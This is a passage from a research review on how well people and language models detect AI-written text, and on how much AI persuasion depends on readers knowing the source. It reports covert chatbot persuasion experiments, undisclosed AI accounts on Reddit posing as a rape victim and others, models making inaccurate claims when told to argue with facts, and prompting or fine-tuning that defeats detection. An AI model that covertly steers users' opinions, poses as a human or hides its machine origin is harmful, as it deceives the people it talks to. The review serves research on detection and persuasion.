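| o1-Pro, revised to sound human | 74.0% | 7.3% | 2.09 | 0% | 0 of 60 |

Including the first batch, the majority was right about 299 of the 300 articles. The one it got wrong was an o1-Pro article about the search for a hidden planet. The readers who focused on vocabulary and sentence structure had found too little in it to object to.

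A single expert was right about 272 of the 300 articles on average, which is still very good but means 28 errors, compared with one for the majority vote. Voting removes most errors as long as the readers don't make the same ones. If five people each catch 92.7 percent of AI articles and their misses are unrelated, a majority will miss only about one in 290. A publisher can pay five readers to check an important manuscript, but someone who receives a suspicious email reads it alone.

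### What the experts noticed

Vocabulary was the most common clue, mentioned in 53 percent of the experts' explanations. The experts recognised words that the models of the time overused, such as "testament", "crucial" and "delve", though some of these are no longer useful cues. Non-experts suspected any rare or fancy word. They also expected people's grammar to be better than a machine's, while the experts had learned that small mistakes are more typical of people. Non-experts took a neutral tone as a sign of AI too, which misled them when they judged newspaper articles.

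Other clues were more about the content. Annotator 1 noticed that the models kept inventing experts with the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63 percent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 percent of the Claude articles. Annotator 5 checked whether quotations sounded like speech, since quotations in AI articles tended to match the style of the surrounding text. Annotator 4 asked whether the details served any purpose. Several annotators distrusted neat, optimistic conclusions. They also noticed that models vary "says" with "notes" and "explains", where human journalists just repeat it.

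These differences in attention help to explain why the vote worked so well, but they also left some readers more prone to error. Annotator 2 relied more than the others on typical AI words and had never used Claude, which overuses different ones. On the Claude articles, this reader's hit rate fell from 96.7 to 80 percent and the false alarm rate rose from 0 to 30 percent. Three other experts who had never used Claude did not have this problem.

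### The case of Annotator 3

Annotator 3, a copyeditor with a master's degree who used ChatGPT daily, had qualified with exactly the 54 correct answers required. In the first batch, this reader caught 86.7 percent of the AI articles and mistook 6.7 percent of the human ones for AI. Annotator 3 then made no mistakes on the Claude articles and two on the paraphrased ones, but recognised only 5 of the 30 o1-Pro articles. In the last batch, Annotator 3 recognised none of the 30 revised articles and mistook one human-written text for AI.

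This happened because Annotator 3 took informal language, such as contractions, slang, "just" and "actually", as a sign of a human writer. Earlier models had seldom written that way, but o1-Pro often did. Formality came up in none of this reader's explanations for the second and third batches, then in 67 percent of them for o1-Pro and 83 percent for the revised articles. Between the first batch and the fourth, Annotator 3 became much more reluctant to say "AI" (the criterion rose from about 0.2 to 1.5) and worse at telling the articles apart (d' fell from about 2.5 to 1.2). Both measures use the usual correction for rates of zero.

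The other four readers hardly noticed the change of model. They caught 95.0 percent of the o1-Pro articles and 92.5 percent of the revised ones, so the fall in the averages is the work of one person. For the view that practised readers can tell, this is encouraging, because four experts out of five resisted a model that had their own notes on how to fool them. (Annotator 1 paid for it with some extra suspicion and took 7 of the 30 human articles in the last batch for AI.)

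But a magazine that had hired only Annotator 3, after that perfect score on Claude, would have accepted every one of the revised articles. Without feedback, neither the magazine nor Annotator 3 would have found out. The panel's majority vote was still perfect on the same batch, which hides the failure. If a second annotator had shared the habit, the other three would all have had to agree, and at their hit rate of 92.5 percent the panel would have caught only about 79 percent of the AI articles.

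### Nine languages

Russell and colleagues tested only English. Wang and colleagues had 19 annotators judge texts in nine languages, including Arabic and Vietnamese. The texts included news, student essays, peer reviews, Wikipedia articles and tweets. The annotators were all native speakers of the language they judged and had a background in natural language processing, the field that builds language models. Their average was 87.6 percent, but results ranged from 50 to 100 percent.

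Most of these tests were forced-choice. If all of them had been, 87.6 percent accuracy would correspond to a d' of about 1.6. For an unbiased reader judging single texts, the same accuracy would correspond to a d' of about 2.3. In the study by Chein and colleagues, participants with no special experience picked the human comment in 78 percent of pairs of social media comments, a d' of about 1.1. The materials are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap between specialists and the public looks smaller here than in the study by Russell and colleagues.

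Two of the datasets used single texts. The annotator was right 80 percent of the time on Russian academic summaries and 50.1 percent of the time on Arabic tweets, which is chance level. On tweets in the Gulf dialect, the annotator recognised 29 percent of those written by AI and mistook 19 percent of those written by humans for AI, which indicates weak sensitivity (a d' of about 0.33) and a strong bias towards answering "human".

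Many datasets had only one annotator, so a score of 50.7 percent on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles may reflect either the texts or the one undergraduate who judged them. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to the genre, since models are trained on a great deal of Wikipedia. The Chinese results are more reliable, because five people compared human and GPT-4o answers to questions from the website Zhihu, and all of them scored 99 or 100 percent.

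Across the languages, annotators found human texts more concrete, with exact figures, dates, places and names. Human texts also varied more in length, structure and mood, and they reflected the local culture and religion, which AI texts often missed. AI texts in other languages sometimes slipped into English. The annotators also treated bullet points and bold type as signs of AI writing, but the researchers acknowledge that human texts may have lost their formatting during collection and conversion. The difference could therefore reflect how the dataset was made more than who wrote the texts. A propagandist could also easily remove the formatting.

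The annotators then wrote new prompts telling the models to avoid these faults. On the 13 datasets they judged again, their average accuracy was 72.5 percent, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.85 if we treat all the tests as pairs. The new prompts had roughly halved the experts' sensitivity.

### Which readers, genres and models

Six of Wang and colleagues' annotators were undergraduates with a year or two of research experience in detecting machine text, and some annotators saw labelled examples before they began. The researchers say they wanted to find the upper limit of human ability and that lay readers might do worse. Russell and colleagues' freelancers show that people can detect machine text this well without being researchers. But they read only 8 to 12 articles an hour and had to justify every answer, unlike people reading a news feed.

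Professional skill with language does not seem to be enough. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 translators in Milan three short stories in Italian, two by GPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. Of the 68 who completed the task, 11 clearly separated the human story from the other two, and 9 separated them just as clearly but the wrong way round. Farrell calculates that guessing would rarely produce 11 successes and infers that these 11 translators used analytical skill. The 9 reversals make that inference doubtful. If 20 people noticed a difference and each tossed a coin to decide which side was human, 11 or more would be right about 41 percent of the time. Only two participants noticed an inconsistency in one AI story, where a character knocks at a door and a doorbell rings. Farrell did not record how much the translators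 used generative AI, so the result is better evidence about language skill than about the kind of practice that Russell and colleagues' experts had.

The view is weaker for fiction. A pilot test by Russell and colleagues with stories from Reddit is hard to use because its table gives false alarm rates between 77 and 93 percent, while the text says that non-experts did better on stories than on articles. The column probably shows the share of human stories that each reader judged correctly. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports interviews with 21 trained writers who had compared human passages with the output of models given extra training on high-quality books. After learning that they had preferred AI text, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. They had been asked which passage they preferred, not who wrote it, so the study shows that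 they lost confidence but did not measure whether they could tell the difference.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the studies tested older models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro all date from 2024, and Wang and colleagues tested models of the same generation, although their paper appeared at a conference in July 2026. Some habits of older models are less common in newer ones. According to *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, GPT-5.4 uses far fewer dashes, and fine-tuning a model to imitate human style can cut the detection rate for creative writing from 97 to 3 percent.

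No published experiment appears to have repeated Russell and colleagues' test with expert readers and the leading models of late 2026. The closest is a small test in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026). One reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, one at a time, without knowing how many were AI-generated. The reader classified 108 correctly, mistaking six AI introductions for human and six human ones for AI. If there were 60 of each, d' is about 2.6, with no bias towards either answer. The reader had first studied a scheme for analysing such introductions and a summary of how the human and AI ones differed, so the result covers only one well-briefed person and one narrow genre.

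There is better evidence that current AI text still differs from human text. Russell and colleagues gave the experts' guidebook to GPT-4o and o1, and neither matched the experts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the newest models need no guidebook. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 percent of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The experiment had no human readers, so it is unknown whether a practised reader would find the same differences.

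Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom check who was right. Some Amazon reviewers accuse a book of being AI-generated, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* leaves open whether those who know AI well are recognising AI writing or guessing. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for AI answers in an online survey. They agreed fairly well with each other, and automatic checks also flagged 80 percent of the participants the raters suspected. The researchers think the raters did well mainly because people who answer surveys with a chatbot make little effort to hide it, and they do not take the result as proof of exceptional skill.

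## The view that detection matters little because AI persuades anyway

According to this view, AI messages and chatbots change people's minds with facts and arguments, which work whether or not the reader thinks a person wrote them. Someone who recognises an AI text would therefore be persuaded about as much as someone who doesn't. If all of this is right, better detection would still help a teacher who marks essays, but it would do little against propaganda.

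There is plenty of evidence that AI changes minds, but much less on whether readers' beliefs about the author affect how much they are persuaded, because most persuasion experiments do not vary those beliefs.

### How far AI moves opinions

AI-written text can change the views of people who only read it. In three experiments with 4,829 people, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), AI messages shifted views even on divisive policies such as a carbon tax. Conversations with AI can have a larger effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom chatted for an average of nine minutes with language models that argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position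 from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. A small Llama model moved them by about 6 points, and by about 9 when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. A persuader therefore does not need the largest models. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

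To measure what conversation adds, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word message instead. In their accepted manuscript, these messages had an effect of 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5, and chatting with the same models added another 2.9 and 3.6 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message on controversial American issues, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the topic or the model.

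Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals tailored to the listener's values did worse than that basic instruction, and personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is consistent with the idea that AI persuades through content, but the content was often false. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, down from 78 percent. Being false did not make claims more persuasive, since a Llama model told to invent information made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

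Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Nature*, December 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a shift of roughly 10 points in Canada and Poland among people who had favoured another candidate.

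Accounts of the American results differ on how far Trump voters moved. Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 towards Harris, while Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, put the Trump voters' shift at 3.9 points. Either figure looks large compared with the effect of political advertising, which shifts less than one percent of votes by the estimate Vargiu and Nai use. But the points measure how people rated the candidates, not how they voted, and the chatbots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote.

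These participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Even a perfect detector would have given them no new information, yet their opinions still shifted. The results do not show how much further their opinions would have shifted if they had thought they were chatting with a person.

### AI against human persuaders

Until recently it was unclear whether AI argued better than people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators were equally good at influencing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at shaping intentions.

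In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 participants with either GPT-4 or another participant for live debates of about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education and political affiliation. The comparison group debated a human without this information.

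With the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's side by 81 percent (95 percent confidence interval 26 to 161). That means GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64 percent of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the information, the increase was 22 percent (−16 to 77), which is compatible with no advantage. Human debaters got no measurable benefit from the information. Personalisation brought only a tiny gain in the British chats, and the contrast is unexplained. One possible reason is that GPT-4 had to keep each contribution to one or two sentences, so a well-chosen argument may have counted for more.

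Participants called GPT-4 an AI in about three out of four debates, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that its style was easy to spot. But participants also mistook 48 percent of human opponents for AI. These rates give a d' of about 0.7 and a c of about −0.3, so participants had modest sensitivity and leaned towards answering "AI". People who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent than people who thought they had debated a human. The researchers stress that the direction of cause is uncertain, because a participant may have inferred from a strong argument that the opponent was an AI. The advantage of GPT-4 with personal information hardly changed when they controlled for participants' beliefs about whether their opponent was an AI.

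A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set a much harder test by recruiting skilled persuaders and paying them to win. Each participant rated a British policy position, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The best performers could win £1,000. The AIs were leading models of late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

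| Human persuaders | Number | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The last row comes from a separate analysis, in which the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. No individual persuader reliably beat the AI's average.

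The AI had a large advantage in speed and length. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, which is good evidence that the two were nearly tied.

The same change made participants rate the AI as 7.5 points more human-like, although it persuaded them 4.2 points less. Seeming more human did not make up for the loss of checkable claims, which fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The experiment does not isolate the effect of knowing the source, because Hackenburg and colleagues neither told participants whether their partner was an AI nor asked them whether they thought it was.

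Participants also did not defend themselves by judging the content. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of .05). If people cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, a large volume of both may be hard to resist for anyone who keeps reading.

In another experiment, the AI competed to raise money for Save the Children against canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The effect on giving had disappeared about four and a half months later. The effects on political attitudes lasted only slightly better. Among people the researchers reached again after five to ten months, the AI's effect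 had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable.

### Whether beliefs about the source matter

Researchers testing whether detection protects people must keep the message the same and change only what people believe about its author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

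Average support for the policies rose by 9.74 points between participants' first and second answers. There was no untreated control group, so part of this rise could come from answering the same question twice. That does not affect the comparison between labels, because all three groups answered twice. Support rose 1.0 point more among participants who saw the human label than among those who saw the AI label (interval −0.8 to 2.9). The AI label and no label differed by 0.1 points (interval about −1.7 to 2.0).

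These intervals are narrow enough to show that most of the effect survived the AI label, but not that the label had no effect. When the researchers left out people who had not believed their label, the gap between the human and AI labels grew to 1.8 points and came close to statistical significance (p = .063). Older participants in particular responded less to the message when it carried the AI label. Both labels also described the author as an expert, which a plain notice that AI wrote the text would not do.

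In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief they held that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. Half thought they were talking with an AI and half with an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two groups. Instructing the model to sound more human made no significant difference either.

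The researchers never said outright that the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45 percent of the people in that group wrote about their partner as a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. A statistical comparison favoured a model with no effect of the label or the style by over 500,000 to 1, but it tested six terms at once, so the evidence that the label alone had no effect is weaker than that ratio.

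Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and got a different result. Compared with a control group, participants who knew they were talking with an AI lost 7.9 points of confidence in their theory. Those who thought they were talking with a human, such as a journalist or a communication student, lost 13.8. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening, although the researchers had expected the AI label to work better because people might feel less judged by a machine.

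The size of the gap is less certain than it appears from the published figures. The main analysis excludes 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, or about a third of those who received the human label, judging by the degrees of freedom. If these people changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, the gap across everyone would be about 4 points instead of 5.9, which would still be a sizeable loss of persuasive power.

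Ballot and colleagues suggest that people weigh the source more carefully when their own health is at stake, and that attitudes to chatbots may have soured since Boissin's experiment. If the second explanation is right, knowing the author can matter more as the public grows warier, which would weaken the view that detection matters little. Beliefs about a chatbot's political bias may matter too, as the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) indicates. Even in the COVID-19 experiment, more than half of the effect remained when people knew they were talking with an AI. Knowing the source can therefore weaken persuasion, but none of these experiments shows that it prevents persuasion altogether.

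### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers measured all these effects in people they paid to read a message or hold a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot platform with web search and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to groups for another eight weeks.

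In one group, the chatbot argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per session. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these other groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Participants knew throughout that they were using an AI, but the researchers hid from the first group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

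Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (interval roughly 0 to 0.069), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points on the five-point answer scale, or about 1 and 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 12-point shift is close to what Hackenburg's teams found in Britain, so the covert effect is unlikely to be small because the participants were unusually hard to persuade.

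Part of the explanation is that few persuasive conversations took place. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw the topic mentioned. After five weeks only a third had seen it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen.

Rarity explains only part of the tenfold difference. Being assigned to the covert group raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If each of those extra people had shifted by 0.36 standard deviations, the group average would have been about 0.18, over five times what the researchers found. Dividing the observed average by 0.51 gives an effect of only about 0.07 for those who saw an argument. The arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation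 in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings did not shift more than others.

Timing probably matters as well. Participants in the open chat gave their opinion immediately afterwards, when persuasion is strongest, while many in the covert group had seen the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of an actual argument was 0.14. That figure is only suggestive because the researchers chose this subgroup after seeing the data, but it is consistent with how steeply the effect faded in the British follow-up.

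Survey experiments may overstate everyday influence because they guarantee that the conversation happens, keep it on one subject, pay people to stay, and usually measure opinions straight away. They measure how a persuasive conversation affects someone who has one. To estimate the effect on a population, researchers also need to know how many people have such conversations and how long the change lasts. Velez and colleagues cite usage figures from the AI company Anthropic in which, a few weeks before the 2026 midterms, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting.

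The experiment could also understate what a determined company might do. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive. They studied one issue, and participants knew they were in a study. However, a bolder chatbot might lose customers, since users found even the cautious one slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

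The open conversation may be the more informative half of the experiment for the argument about detection. Participants rated that chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than the one that chatted about autumn, a difference of 1.55 standard deviations. They recognised the machine and its purpose, and their opinions still moved by the equivalent of 12 points. The covert chatbot had little effect mainly because it said so little on the subject, so its weak effect didn't depend on many users detecting it.

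### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

The scarcity of political conversations with chatbots matters less on social media, where people often read arguments from strangers without asking a chatbot for anything. Researchers from the University of Zurich tried to study this setting on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they posted AI-generated comments for several months from accounts that seemed to belong to people, without telling the users or moderators. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

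Users of the forum can give an award to a comment that changes their mind. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes draft results in which AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones by this measure. The draft also states that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers later decided not to publish, so the figures deserve little weight. The awards are also given publicly in a forum devoted to changing one's mind, and they don't show that the new opinions lasted.

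The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against AI comments. Others feared that users would stop trusting one another. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university called the risks minimal but formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands (404 Media, *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*).

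The false identities also make the experiment a poor example of AI persuading people who know its source. Readers can check facts about a carbon tax no matter who supplies them, but a story of surviving rape or growing up black is evidence only if somebody lived it. A reader who knew a language model had written the story would have good reason to ignore it. Detection could therefore matter a great deal for arguments that rest on personal experience. The experiments by Gallegos and Boissin used facts and evidence, so they did not test that kind of argument.

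## Whether the difference is missing from the text or missed by the reader

Readers may fail to recognise AI text either because it does not differ from human text or because they overlook or misinterpret the differences. If AI texts follow exactly the same patterns as human ones, no amount of skill will help, and the view that readers cannot tell is correct. If the texts do differ, better readers could learn to tell them apart, as the view that practised readers can tell assumes. A score near 50 percent fits both explanations, so researchers have to measure how far the texts differ separately from how well people judge them.

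### Encoding and readout

Zhao and colleagues designed their short-story experiments to test whether the difference is missing from the text or missed by the reader. They call the information a text contains about its author the "encoding", and a judge's use of that information the "readout". The texts were answers to questions about eight very short stories in which characters lie, joke or misunderstand each other. The GPT-4 experiment used 119 pairs of one human and one AI answer, and the GPT-5 experiment used 120. Sixteen people judged each pair. Half had to identify the AI answer and half the human one, and each answer came first half of the time. Each model also judged the pairs that contained its own answers.

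To measure encoding, the researchers scored every answer on twelve features, including length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition and emotional language. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical classifier that adds up the weighted differences between the two answers in a pair. It identified the author correctly for 98.3 percent of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5 percent of the GPT-5 pairs. These figures are a minimum, because the answers may also differ in ways the features do not capture. The researchers chose the features from cues the judges had mentioned, so a reader could in principle notice any of them.

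The judges' results varied much more. The table gives d' as the researchers reported it, not divided by √2, and the estimated share of correct choices.

| Judge | AI answers by | Asked to find the AI | Asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 (about 78%) | 1.10 (about 73%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 (about 66%) | −1.11 (about 27%) |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 (about 66%) | 0.27 (about 56%) |
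| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 (about 91%) | 2.01 (about 90%) |

The percentages could be off by about three points. Zhao and colleagues calculated d' for each pair from four judgments in each order, so their correction for perfect scores limits d' to about 2.6. GPT-5's values are therefore close to the maximum, and its accuracy is about the same as the classifier's.

People did worse partly because GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones, as the classifier's lower accuracy shows. But the drop in the classifier's accuracy corresponds to a fall in d' of only about a third, from 3.0 to 2.0, whereas people's d' fell by 43 percent when they looked for the AI answer and by 75 percent when they looked for the human one. The 3.0 is imprecise, because small changes in near-perfect accuracy change d' a great deal. Even so, people clearly did not use most of the information that remained in the answers.

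### Which features carried the difference

GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than the human ones and had fewer typing errors. Length was by far the easiest of these clues to use, and people correctly took the longer answer to be the AI's. When GPT-4 was the judge, it tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human, which explains why it did so badly at finding the human.

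Unlike earlier models' answers, GPT-5's were not much longer than human ones. They were now distinguishable by their denser punctuation and lack of typing errors. Readers relied only weakly on these features and still gave considerable weight to length, which had become almost useless as a clue. Zhao and colleagues suggest that readers had formed their habits on earlier models and had not changed those habits since.

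The researchers measured how well judges' use of cues matched the truth by comparing the cue weights that best predicted the author with those that best predicted the judges' choices. The score is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. When people looked for the AI answer, their score fell from 0.78 with GPT-4's answers to 0.62 with GPT-5's. When they looked for the human answer, it fell from 0.70 to 0.35. As a judge, GPT-5 scored 0.92 in both tasks.

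Frequent chatbot users had higher sensitivity (d') only when they looked for GPT-5's answer. They no longer relied on length and gave more weight to punctuation and typing errors. This supports the idea that exposure corrects outdated habits, but frequent users had no such advantage when they looked for the human answer. People also chose how much to use chatbots, so frequent users may differ from others in ways unrelated to practice.

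The experiment covers a narrow kind of writing. The human writers were taking a test, and they made typing errors that helped identify their work as human but that a newspaper would correct. The researchers also didn't ask the models to sound human, so the 92.5 percent applies to GPT-5's ordinary output, not to a persona like the one that fooled Jones and Bergen's interrogators.

### What judges say about their own cues

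Each judge also had to explain their choice in writing. GPT-4o coded the explanations for the same twelve features, and two experimenters checked a tenth of them. With GPT-4's answers, the features people mentioned matched the ones that predicted their choices fairly well, scoring about 0.63 on the same scale from −1 to 1. With GPT-5's answers, the match was no better than chance among people who looked for the AI.

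GPT-5 was a far better judge than people, but its explanations were less accurate than theirs, scoring 0.30. It described detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, although it was more likely to label a text human when it had them. Asking judges to explain their choices is therefore a poor way to find valid cues, even when the judges are nearly always right.

### How fast language models improved as judges

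A much larger comparison shows how recently language models became good at this task. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. They gave each model one document at a time, without tools or examples, and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The answers can differ, because a person may write up a model's ideas in their own words or have a model polish a draft. The table shows results on a sample of 860 documents.

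| Judge | Year | Prose correct | Ideas correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Guessing) | | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

When a person or model fails to find a difference between texts, that doesn't show there is none. A researcher who used GPT-4o as the judge in 2024 could have wrongly concluded that the texts contained almost no information about their authors. Claude Fable 5.2 found that information in the same documents two years later.

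Many of the documents came from public collections that the models might have seen in training, so the researchers also tested the models on 200 stories from after their training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percent lower than on the other fiction. Some explanations cited dates in the text, for example as evidence that a document was older than language models. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four verdicts changed for each of three leading models, no more than when the same question was asked twice.

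Most of the remaining mistakes were on polished drafts, where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in these drafts only 81 percent of the time. The researchers count even the lightest model edit as AI prose, and one collection includes edits that changed a median of 2 percent of the words. With so few words changed, the difference may be missing from the text.

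The models' explanations broadly agreed with each other and with earlier research. The models associated hedged claims and openly stated morals with AI, and precise factual detail with people. Given Zhao and colleagues' results, that agreement is weak evidence that the models relied on these cues to reach their verdicts. But the explanations did play some part, since the models were more accurate when asked for observations before the verdict.

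### Valid cues and the cues that judges use

Laubrock applies the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, a general model of judgment, to AI text. In this model, a judge cannot see who wrote a text and has to infer it from visible cues. Each cue has a validity, meaning how well it predicts the author, and a utilisation, meaning how much weight the judge gives it. A judge can fail because the text offers no valid cues, because the judge ignores them, or because the judge reads them the wrong way round. Only the last of these makes the judge do worse than chance.

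The model helps explain the results for Laubrock's 25-word German chat messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies separated human from AI messages with a d' of 1.73, so even such short messages contained valid cues. Human readers did nearly as well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.82 (a d' of about 1.3), even though the AI messages came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

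Language models did worse on these messages. In pilot work, four commercial models, including the two that had written the AI messages, labeled at most 16 percent of those messages as AI. Their confidence ratings show that this was partly due to a high threshold for answering "AI". Claude Opus 4.6's ratings gave an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it had some ability to tell AI messages from human ones, but its threshold was extremely high. These messages were far shorter than the documents in the study by Desai and colleagues, which averaged 751 words, and the judges were older models.

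Laubrock then examined six smaller open-weight models, because researchers can inspect their internal states. Classifiers trained on those states distinguished the AI's chat messages from the students', with a median d' of 1.35. But the models' own answers often ranked the messages in the wrong order. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had a d' of −0.81. Several models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, but in these chats such features were more typical of the students. Laubrock suggests that the models had learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate, though his data cannot test this directly. He compares this to how human readers rely on plausible but invalid cues such as first-person pronouns.

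Correcting the weights was easy, but it improved detection on some kinds of text and worsened it on another. Laubrock trained one small model on about 2,000 German news articles with correct author labels. Its d' was 2.18 on newspaper segments from another source and 1.39 on textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 for a model trained on the same articles with random labels. On the chat messages, its d' was −0.58, compared with −0.21 for the random-label model. Some features that indicated AI writing in the news indicated human writing in the chats, and even a simple word-frequency classifier trained on the news tended to rank human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones.

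These experiments tested programs, and people may not learn as quickly or make the same mistake. But the results show that a judge who applies cues from one genre to another can do worse than if they knew no cues, even when the cues are valid in the first genre. An editor who has learned to recognise AI news reports should not assume that the same signs work for text messages.

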